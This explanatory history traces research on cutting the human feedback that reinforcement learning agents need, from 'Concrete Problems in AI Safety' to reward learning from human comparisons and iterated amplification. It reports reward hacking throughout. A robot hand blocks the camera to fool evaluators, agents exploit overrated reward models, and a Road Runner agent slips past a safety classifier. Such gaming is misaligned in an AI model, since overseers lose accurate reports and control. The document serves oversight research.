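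The paper's recurring example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so designers use signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. These mostly agree with what the user would conclude after a full examination. But a robot that throws out somebody's phone along with the sweet wrappers leaves no visible dirt. Asking people whether they have lost anything would reveal the mistake, but the robot can't ask very often.

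Relying on easily checked signs also worsens two other problems the paper describes. A careful evaluation would penalise the robot for breaking a vase and sweeping up the pieces, or for hiding a mess, but a check for dirt would miss both. Amodei and colleagues therefore look for better ways to use a "limited oversight budget", such as combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

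According to a footnote in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on Christiano's essay. The paper has the same definition, the same choice between random and requested labels, and the same poor baseline that ignores unlabelled episodes. It repeats the essay's safety argument more cautiously, saying that rare but reliable rewards "may incentivize communication and transparency". In place of the essay's price formula, it asks only that the agent be economical with feedback requests and training time. The paper also lets the agent see its reward on single timesteps, whereas the formula counts whole episodes.

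Amodei and colleagues describe how the robot might build a chain of proxies. It first learns from a few detailed human evaluations that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts their results well. Later it learns that visible dirt predicts the answer. This resembles Christiano's progression from one-minute answers to two-day answers, except that the robot has to find the proxies itself and learn when each one stops being valid.

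### Approaches and proposed tests

The most direct approach on the paper's list is reward prediction, in which a model estimates the missing rewards and uncertain estimates are given less weight. Amodei and colleagues thought this very feasible because many reinforcement learning algorithms already train something similar. To reduce the number of labels needed, the agent could also learn to recognise salient events and ask for their rewards.

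The agent can also use unlabelled steps in the formula for Q(s, a), since they lack only the reward r. Suppose scored games have taught the agent that situation B is worth 10 points, and an unscored game shows a move from A to B. If the reward model predicts that the move itself earns nothing, and γ is 0.9, the agent can value the move at 0.9 × 10 = 9 without a new label. An agent that plans with a model of its environment can use the same steps to improve that model.

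"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes two proposals besides semi-supervised reinforcement learning. One is distant supervision, in which people provide information about many decisions at once, or rough hints about the right evaluations. For example, they might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or write a rule that generates many weak labels. Most of this work had dealt with separate examples, and Amodei and colleagues noted that agents would be harder because their feedback is more interactive and their examples aren't independent.

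The other proposal is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and rewards sub-agents for carrying them out. If a cleaning robot makes ten decisions such as "clean the kitchen", and each takes a thousand movements, a person needs to score ten things instead of 10,000. The sub-agents get plenty of reward, but from another program. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that they may then act against the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent may act against a person's.

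In the first, very simple experiments, an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart or swing up a pendulum, and sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes. The aim is for it to learn nearly as quickly as an agent that sees every reward. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes success as quite likely because these tasks have such simple rewards. If learning took no longer, Christiano's measure for a run of 10,000 episodes would fall from 10.01 million to 1.01 million.

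The next proposed test is Atari games, where an agent should be able to learn from the score on the screen after a few direct rewards. In harder versions, it might be able to change the displayed score without changing the real one, or have to pause the game to see the score. If no score were visible, it might learn by asking a few questions, such as how many points it got when a certain enemy ship blew up. Amodei and colleagues propose tasks with complicated rewards, such as robot locomotion, only after Atari. A person could provide the labels for these tasks if the agent needed few enough. The early tests would therefore use a program in place of the person to measure how few labels an agent needs.

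### Paying to see a reward

Christiano's yardstick penalises the use of labels so that researchers can compare methods. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, puts the penalty into the agent's own objective. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward for it. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it doesn't see, minus a fixed amount c > 0 for each reward it sees.

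They began with the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. An invented example shows why the value of checking the result of one more pull is hard to work out. Suppose a payout is worth 1 point and the player loses 2 points for each result they check. Machine A has paid out on 6 of the 10 pulls the player checked, and machine B on 4 of 10. If the player checks B once more and it pays out, B will have 5 out of 11, or 45%, and A will still lead with 60%. One check can't change the player's choice, so taken alone it's worth nothing, and a player who values checks one at a time will stop checking.

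But B may be the better machine. Six payouts in a row would bring its record to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, and the player would switch. If B really pays 0.1 points more per pull, discovering this with 10,000 pulls left gains the player about 1,000 points, and six looks use up 12. The value of the next look therefore depends on the looks that might follow and what they would show, so the player needs a plan for every combination of results. Krueger and colleagues say the work needed for an exact solution grows like n²ᴷ for n pulls and K machines. That formula gives a trillion for two machines and 1,000 pulls, and 10⁴⁸ for six machines and 10,000 pulls.

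Ordinary reinforcement learners have good rules of thumb for exploring, even without an exact solution. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) explain why these fail when observing a reward carries a penalty c. Many algorithms make an optimistic or plausible guess about the rewards and act as though it were true. An agent that already knew the rewards would never accept the penalty to observe them, so these algorithms never observe a reward and never learn. Algorithms that learn by trial and error instead end up not observing rewards either, because taking an action and observing its reward always earns c less than taking the same action without observing.

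Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic. The player estimates how many looks in a row it would take for the second-best machine to overtake the best, and multiplies that number by c. The player then estimates the loss from committing to the current favourite for the remaining pulls. If that loss, times an adjustable factor, is larger than the product, the player keeps looking. Otherwise it stops looking for good. Stopping permanently makes sense because a pull without a look teaches the player nothing and leaves fewer pulls on which to use a later discovery.

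For machines A and B, the formula gives ten looks, or 20 points. If the player expects to lose 0.02 points per pull by settling on A, and the adjustable factor is 1, looking is worthwhile when more than 1,000 pulls remain.

In tests over 10,000 pulls, with a penalty of 2 or 50 for each look, the heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in the penalty. Two of the other methods ignored the penalty and sometimes did badly as a result.

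Krueger and colleagues also tried tasks with several steps. In such tasks, some rewards are not worth seeing, however small the penalty for seeing them. For example, every chess game begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve any decision. An agent can also learn where its moves lead without seeing rewards, as it can from unlabelled episodes. No method did best in every test, and in one task with a high penalty for seeing rewards, never seeing them worked remarkably well. The test environments had about ten situations each, and Krueger and colleagues warned against treating the tests as a rigorous evaluation.

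### The 2018 follow-up

Schulze and Evans illustrate the problem with a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the two treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but standard bandit methods can't be used to find that point because they leave out the cost of evaluation.

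Their algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates many possible futures before each decision. In each simulation, it draws a possible world from the agent's current beliefs and plays forward in it, sometimes giving up reward for information. It then averages the results. An earlier algorithm, BAMCP, did this too but seldom sought information, because its simulated agent acted almost at random after getting it, which made the information seem not worth the lost reward. In BAMCP++, the simulated agent learns during the simulation and uses what it finds.

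BAMCP++ did much better than BAMCP on a small problem. Schulze and Evans used two machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time, deducted half a point per look, and allowed at most 40 pulls. With more than 15 pulls, BAMCP++ scored close to a player who always chose the better machine and took three looks, while BAMCP did little better than chance. With 15 pulls, BAMCP++ failed to recognise that the first look was worthwhile, even after simulating 100,000 futures. Looking helps only if the player then uses the information almost perfectly, and most simulated futures contain mistakes.

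On 25 random tasks with five situations and three actions each, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2 points, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that gives up points to see the reward the first N times the agent takes each action. The mind-changing heuristic scored 48.5. On a larger task that required planning over 250 steps, the simple rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because the same number of simulations covered a much smaller part of the possible futures. An Atari game lasts thousands of steps, and its screen can show vastly more situations than these tasks contain.

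### What became of the proposals

On the day *Concrete Problems* appeared, OpenAI reported that some of the paper's problems were already being integrated into Gym, its collection of test tasks for agents. *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, a page of notes on a personal website, lists a Gym task named SemiSupervisedPendulumRandom-v0, so the pendulum test apparently existed as software. Neither this test nor the 10% cartpole test seems to have led to a published result. Amodei's slides from January 2017, *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, still listed "scalable supervision" among the five problems but had demonstrations only for reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift.

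The first algorithm called semi-supervised reinforcement learning came from a group mostly at Berkeley. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) credited Christiano and *Concrete Problems* with the idea but changed the problem. In Christiano's version, any episode might come with a reward, but few did. Finn and colleagues gave the agent access to its reward without limit in a small set of situations, and never in the others. Their example is a self-driving car that practises on closed courses and must then keep learning on public roads.

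Finn and colleagues' method trains an agent where rewards are available and treats its runs as demonstrations of the goal. The agent then practises in the new situations, while the method infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and trains the agent on it. They tested this on a simulated arm that has to reach a target. After 200 attempts with rewards, the arm succeeded in 75% of tests that covered a wider range of arm weights. After 900 more attempts without rewards, it succeeded in 98%. If each attempt counts as an episode, Christiano's measure gives 200,200 for the first 200 attempts and 900 for the next 900. The success rate of a simulated cheetah that jumps over walls rose from 56% to 79%, while one that received the true reward everywhere reached 86%.

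The same experiments give some reason for caution about reward prediction, the most direct approach in *Concrete Problems*. Finn and colleagues also trained a model to predict the reward from the labelled situations and used it in the new ones. This helped the cheetah, which reached 73%, but the arm fell to 60%. In a task that required steering around an obstacle, success fell to 29%, compared with 65% for an agent that had no further practice. The obstacle was taller than any the model had seen, and a predictor can go wrong outside the labelled situations. However, a program computed all the rewards, so the experiments don't show how many human judgements such training would need.

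Christiano and Amodei themselves applied reward prediction to Atari games in 2017, training the reward model on people's comparisons. But the general question of how many reward labels are needed stayed open. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research he hoped to fund, includes semi-supervised reinforcement learning among directions he thought were probably neglected. He asks how few labels would be enough for the problems that matter, and how anyone could work this out in advance. The cartpole test would not have answered that, since success on a task with a simple reward gives little idea of how many labels a task with a complicated one needs.

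Researchers still use the name, but for several different problems. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) is about learning from recorded behaviour that people have only partly annotated. One of its methods gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero. Because the recordings are fixed, the agent can't ask for a judgement of a new action. *Online Semi-Supervised Learning in Contextual Bandits with Episodic Reward* (2020) is closer to Christiano's random labels, because the learner sees the reward for its choice only some of the time, but the setting is a bandit problem rather than a game. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, use semi-supervised learning where rewards are nearly always zero. That is a different difficulty from missing rewards, because an agent that sees a zero knows what it earned.

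The idea of paying for each reward is easier to trace through later work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) credits Krueger and colleagues with laying the groundwork for it and follows the work through Schulze and Evans to a 2023 study of bandits with costly rewards. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses a related case, where the reward function is known but expensive to evaluate. It uses active learning to make a substitute for that function more accurate in the situations the agent visits.

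The current problem most similar to the 2016 one is the monitored Markov decision process, in which the agent interacts with both its task and a monitor that determines which rewards it can see. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) treats active reinforcement learning as one case of it. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, which reveals the rewards but carries a penalty. The best behaviour is to collect the reward with monitoring off, but the agent has to press the button at some point to find out where the reward is. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also defines the best achievable behaviour when some rewards can never be observed. Christiano's version left out this case, since any episode could in principle be labelled.

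## 2017: the first measurements of how much human time training takes

Christiano's 2016 measure, N + 1000F, relied on a guess about the cost of a label. In June 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which gave actual figures. They trained agents on people's choices between short video clips and reported how many choices each task took, how long people spent on them and what that time would cost at the minimum wage. No task took more than about five hours of judging. Five weeks later, in *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues estimated that their own way of using human judgement would take at least a year of somebody's time on one of the harder Atari games.

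### Three processes side by side

The 2017 system trains two neural networks, the agent's policy and a reward model that supplies the numbers in place of a game score.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, a program takes pairs of clips from that play and sends them to a person to choose between. In the third, training adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices, and the first process then uses the updated model. Because no process has to wait for the others, an agent can get through 50 million steps in about a day while people judge a few thousand pairs of clips.

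Each clip lasts one to two seconds. In Atari games it covers 25 of the agent's steps, or 1.7 seconds of play. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors did most of the judging. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and those judging Atari games first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happen and ignore how the agent got there. For example, a clip in which the agent shoots an enemy ship beats one in which the enemy shoots the agent, even if the agent in the second clip has reached a higher level.

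The group blacked out the on-screen score and hid the end of each game so that the agent had no other source of information about the goal. An agent that can detect when a game ends can learn to avoid dying.

### From a choice to a reward

A person's choice covers two whole clips, but the agent needs a number for every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two with a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which developers later used for language models as well. Let L be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps of the left clip, and R the same sum for the right clip. The chance that the person prefers the left clip is then

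P(left) = e^L / (e^L + e^R)

Only the difference between L and R matters, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose the reward model predicts 0.04 for each of the 25 steps in the left clip and zero for every step in the right one. Then L is 1, R is 0, and P(left) is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The person chooses the left clip, where the agent hit a ship. The *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicted the choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person chose:

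loss = −log P(chosen clip)

Here the loss is 0.31, and it would have been 1.31 if the person had chosen the right-hand clip. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over the recorded comparisons, which raises the predictions for the left-hand clip and lowers them for the right-hand one. If L rises to 2 and R falls to −1, the probability becomes 95% and the loss drops to 0.05. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, so it moves the two sums closer together.

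One comparison doesn't show which of the 25 steps in a clip the person liked. The network can learn that only from many comparisons. If the preferred clips tend to show an exploding ship and have little else in common, the network can reduce its loss most by predicting high reward for explosions.

People also press the wrong key, and the plain formula gives these mistakes too much weight. When L is six points above R, the formula gives the right-hand clip about a 0.25% chance of being chosen, so a single mistake produces a loss of 6, as much as nineteen comparisons like the first one above. The group therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The probability becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05, which never goes above 95%, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

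### What 700 and 5,500 labels bought

The first tests used eight tasks with simulated robots, such as making a one-legged machine hop forwards. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also ran each task with a synthetic judge, a program that always picks the clip with more true reward. A human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a synthetic one. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback worked better than synthetic feedback, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright.

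Atari games were harder. The group tried seven, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, so 5,500 human choices could be equivalent to about 3,300 by a flawless judge. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels beat training on the game's own score. Points come from passing other cars, which a beginner rarely does by accident, but people also gave credit for getting closer.

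The Qbert agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to look at. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), also listed Breakout as a failure. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described another failure, unrelated to the number of labels. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which made each label more accurate without taking more human time.

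Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and the runs with human labels took between 30 minutes and five hours. These figures are roughly consistent. At that pace, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes and the 5,500 used for Atari take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so the Atari contractors must have worked near the fast end to finish within five hours. The fifteen benchmark tasks used about 44,000 human labels in total. At a thousand an hour, that is 44 hours of work, or about $320 at the US minimum wage. Two years earlier, Christiano had called the expense of feedback a serious obstacle to experiments.

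The group also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips, but the result was less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers judged these clips themselves, and contractors with only a short description of the goal might have needed more comparisons.

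### Which clips, and when

To choose its questions, the system trained three reward models on different random samples of the same comparisons. Before each batch, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. If the models gave the left clip a 90%, 92% and 95% chance of being preferred, the person's answer would change little, but if they gave it 15%, 50% and 90%, at least one model would be badly wrong and the answer would help correct it.

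This is the active learning that Christiano had hoped for in 2015, but in some tasks it made the agents perform worse than asking about random pairs did. These tests used the synthetic judge, so confusing clips can't explain the result. Disagreement among the three models may have been a poor measure of uncertainty, because models trained on the same few thousand comparisons can make the same mistakes. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and said that ideally they would estimate the value of each answer, as Krueger and colleagues had tried to do with bandits. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that choosing clips by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they chose clips at random.

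The timing of the labels mattered more. When the group collected every label at the start of training, from the play of an untrained agent, the results were poor. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they returned the ball in the same pattern forever. Leike and colleagues explained that the agent later reaches situations for which the reward model has no feedback. The model may predict too high a reward there, and the agent then learns to seek out those situations.

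The normal schedule spread the labels over the whole run. In Atari games, people judged 500 pairs before the agent had learned anything. The labeling rate then fell to half its starting value after five million steps and to a tenth after 45 million. By design, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run it had dropped the oldest 2,500. Christiano had argued in *Efficient feedback*, without measurements, that ratings go out of date as a system changes. Now he had an experiment in which training on old labels alone failed.

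He had also expected comparisons to work better than scores. They worked much better for the simulated robots, because the size of the rewards varied so much that a network had trouble predicting them. On Atari games neither was consistently better. The group based the length of the clips on measurements of human time. People needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their judging time grew linearly with the length of the clip. The group tried to use the shortest length at which that happened. A longer clip gave more information per label but less per frame.

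Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

### Checking "less than 1%"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that people judged "less than 1%" of the agent's experience. The step counts in its appendix support this figure. An Atari run used 5,500 comparisons, each with two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

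The claim doesn't hold for all the new behaviours.

| Task | Comparisons | Play shown to people | Total play | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | 5,500 | 275,000 steps | 50 million steps | 0.55% |
| Backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | 70 hours | 1.1% |
| Keeping level in Enduro | 1,300 | 65,000 steps | 4 million frames | 1.6% |

The backflip share is about 1%, since 900 and 70 are both rounded, and it assumes the 1.5-second clips that the group used for robots. The Enduro share could be even higher. Each agent step covers four frames of an Atari game, so if "frames" means those drawn by the console, the agent took only a million steps and people saw 6.5% of them. These runs were short, but even a short run needs enough labels to define the goal.

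Leike and colleagues gave a smaller figure for the same work, writing that a person reviews around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. The abstract that the conference listed for Christiano and colleagues' paper also gives 0.1%, but the abstract printed in the paper's conference version gives "less than 1%". For an Atari run, 0.1% would be 1,000 comparisons. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues reported that the feedback needed can be "as little as 1%" of the agent's actions, which makes 1% a minimum instead of a maximum.

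### Twenty-five dollars against thirty-six

A footnote in the longer version of the paper estimates the cost of one Atari run. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor, which cost about $700 a month, or about $25 for the run. The group estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further already had "diminishing returns", because computing cost about as much as the feedback.

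The total is $61. Halving the number of labels saves $18. Cutting it to a tenth saves about $32, and a further tenfold cut saves only about $3 more, because the $25 for the machine remains. At these prices, a label costs as much as 14,400 steps of play. An Atari game lasts thousands of steps, so one label cost as much as a few games, far fewer than the thousand episodes in Christiano's yardstick.

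The footnote shows that researchers of the period examined the assumption that feedback was scarce. Christiano had written more than anyone about the cost of feedback, and once he had a method that worked, he calculated what it cost. The result gave him less reason to worry about tasks of this kind, but he had not measured whether it would carry over to judgements that take longer than a few seconds. If each comparison took ten minutes, the same 5,000 labels would take 833 hours and cost about $6,000, compared with $25 for computing, and using fewer labels would again save a lot of money.

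The minimum wage is also a low estimate of what such labels cost an employer. It leaves out the work of finding contractors, writing their instructions and scheduling their work around the agent's training. The contractors signed up for slots on a spreadsheet, and sometimes had to wait for the agent because the server had run out of clips. Progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. For two of the robots, a researcher did the labelling because time was short.

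The group didn't present a single view either. In the same month as the paper, Leike and colleagues wrote that people had to review several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. OpenAI promised to keep working on reducing the amount of feedback needed. The conference version of the paper has neither the footnote nor the sentence about diminishing returns. Both positions are reasonable, since the footnote is about the cost of training on a video game and Leike and colleagues were considering harder tasks.

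### A person who watches every frame

Saunders and colleagues wanted an agent to learn without making a single disastrous mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't achieve this, because an agent learns that an action is bad by taking it or a similar one. So they had a person check each move in a game before the agent made it. If the move would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for attempting it. The program recorded every situation and move, and whether the person had blocked it.

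The game had to run slowly enough for a human to react. After 4.5 hours, the researchers stopped and trained a classifier, which they called the Blocker, to make the same decisions as the person. They set it to block many safe moves rather than let a dangerous one through. The Blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so the researchers chose some events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The person overseeing the agent could prevent all of these at the last moment, so needed no skill at the game.

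Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker intervening, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for heading into the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths still occurred, but their rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

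In a comparison run, the agent lost a large amount of reward for each catastrophe but nobody blocked its moves, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the network forgot what it had learned. As the agent got better at avoiding the forbidden zone, it had fewer experiences of the penalty to learn from. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently.

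Road Runner caused trouble because an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented nearly all deaths early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looked different from the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting a few wrong labels among the 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

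### From four hours to years

The report of the Pong experiment breaks the human time C into three numbers. It starts from the time per label multiplied by the number of labels, and since most of what the person sees is safe, it splits the number of labels in two:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker to recognise them, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

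The value of ρ was so small only because the agent was a beginner that kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break, for a rule as simple as "keep away from the bottom of the screen". Labelling takes more human time with a better agent because it rarely makes the mistakes that the Blocker needs to learn from.

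The estimate of at least a year for 100 million frames is for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent might need that many frames to reach every room that has a ledge. At the speed measured in Pong, a person would take two and a half years to watch them all without breaks.

These figures can change a great deal depending on how the agent encounters catastrophes. In Space Invaders, after being blocked under the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and hardly ever went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting a full set of examples would take 70 hours of watching. When they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right, 4.5 hours were enough. For harder games, they suggested sending out agents to look for catastrophes early on and calling the person only when an agent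 enters unfamiliar territory. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later added a learned model of the environment, which the program uses to simulate the next few steps and take over before the danger becomes unavoidable. This method had fewer catastrophes than the 2017 one across five simulated tasks, but it kept the opening phase in which every step is labelled.

### Why five hours and a year can both be right

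Owain Evans, who worked on *Trial without Error*, read a draft of the preferences paper, and Jan Leike, who worked on the preferences paper, commented on *Trial without Error*. The two papers' estimates differ because they used the labels for different purposes.

Labelling 50 million steps of Atari play one by one, at 0.8 seconds each, would take about 11,100 hours. Christiano and colleagues cut this to five hours by showing people only one step in 180, and by showing the steps in clips, which people can judge much faster. Comparing two 25-step clips took three to five seconds, or at most 0.1 seconds per step. Five hours for 275,000 steps is consistent with this, at about 0.07 seconds per step. Together, the two changes reduced human time by a factor of about 2,200, in line with the group's claim of roughly three orders of magnitude.

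Somebody who has to stop every catastrophe can't use either saving. People compare clips after the events in them have happened, which is too late to prevent anything, and a small sample will usually miss rare events. The agent in *Trial without Error* still attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100,000 frames after it had learned to play Pong. At that rate, the 275,000 steps in an Atari run's clips would include about three attempts, but the Blocker had needed 120.

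Mistakes also matter more for the Blocker than for a reward model. A reward model can be wrong about many clips and still train an agent to play well, because errors in different directions partly cancel out and the agent can die thousands of times while people correct the model. The Blocker fails if it misses one catastrophe. Just to be 95% sure that it misses a catastrophe less than once in a million steps, people would have to check about three million steps and find no misses, which would take 667 hours at 0.8 seconds per step.

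Giving an agent a rough idea of a goal took little human labeling in 2017, but ruling out a rare event took a great deal. Most of the early arguments about how much human time feedback would take lack this distinction. Christiano came close to it in *AI control on the cheap*, where he wrote that the need to handle adversarial errors sets the minimum rate of checking.

### Demonstrations, and 6,800 labels

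In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues, a group from DeepMind and OpenAI that included Leike and Amodei, asked whether people could give the agent more information per hour. They estimated that a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits an hour. A person playing the game provides far more, because every move is an example. So they first trained the agent to copy recordings of an expert playing, then improved it with comparisons.

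The recordings for the nine games range from about 10,000 to 75,000 steps, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. The comparisons followed four schedules, of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, which take about 9, 4.5, 2.3 and 1.5 hours at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed. The full schedule of 6,800 labels covers at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.68%.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores anything, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. The demonstrations also produced labels without further human work. The program paired each clip from the agent's first attempts with a clip from the expert and marked the expert's as better, which gave two extra comparisons for every one that a person made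 at that stage. With these and only 3,400 labels, the agent did better on the worst of the nine games than it did on the median game with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

Most of these runs used a synthetic judge. When contractors did the judging, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, but these seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points for dying, and the agent became passive. A bigger budget for contractors would probably not have fixed this, since more labels of the same kind would have taught the same passivity.

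They also tested whether a finished reward model could be reused. They froze the models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training both together in any game, and it was much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model overrated and nobody was labelling it. When people kept labelling during training, they could correct such loopholes soon after the agent began to use them. Each new agent may therefore need its own few thousand labels, which would make the $36 a price per run.

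In the same experiments, Ibarz and colleagues ran a small test of the hope behind semi-supervised reinforcement learning, that unlabelled experience could replace labels. Every frame the agent sees is an unlabelled example for the reward model, so they applied a leading semi-supervised technique from image recognition to these frames. It hardly reduced the number of labels they needed, and it made training less stable. They could not tell whether the technique was unsuited to Atari's graphics or whether such methods are a poor fit for reward learning in general.

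## 2018 and 2019: tasks people cannot judge, and the first language models trained on human comparisons

In 2017, people trained agents on behavior that was easy to judge. A contractor with a one-sentence description could tell a good hop from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October 2018) addressed tasks that no person can judge.

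Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by the source of the training signal, meaning the labels, rewards or examples a system learns from. A program can supply the signal for a game of Go by checking who won. For other tasks, a person can supply it by labelling an image, steering a robot or choosing between two attempts at a task. They called the remaining tasks "beyond human scale" and gave as examples making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough information to tell whether an agent has done them well.

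This shortage differs from the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the cleaning robot's owner could judge the office correctly in a few hours but couldn't spare those hours often. No one working alone could correctly judge a large network's security, however much time they had.

People can eventually judge some of these tasks by their results. A city could build a transit system and see how it fares, but each data point would take ten years, and hiring more raters wouldn't shorten the wait. Developers who can't wait usually settle for a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, which an agent can learn to manipulate.

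### A person who hands out questions

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a human expert H trains an agent X. H breaks a question into smaller ones, passes them to copies of X, and works out an answer from the replies, so H doesn't have to solve the whole problem or judge a finished answer. To compare two transit designs, H might ask which serves more people, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer, and X learns to produce that answer directly.

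At first X answers at random, so it learns only the answers that H can work out unaided. Once X can give those, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. Even if ten copies of X working together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from answers better than its own.

Christiano had proposed much the same loop in ALBA in February 2016, but with a series of agents that learned from scores. In May 2018, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described amplification as training three models: one answers questions, one picks subquestions and one combines the replies. The October paper merges the last two and trains a single agent, X, that keeps improving. X also copies the amplified answer instead of learning from scores, although Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use a learned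 reward.

Answering every question this way would take far too much of H's time, so they trained another model, H′, to imitate H. A program records the subquestions H asks and H's final answer. H′ learns to predict both, and then H′ and X together produce the answers X learns from.

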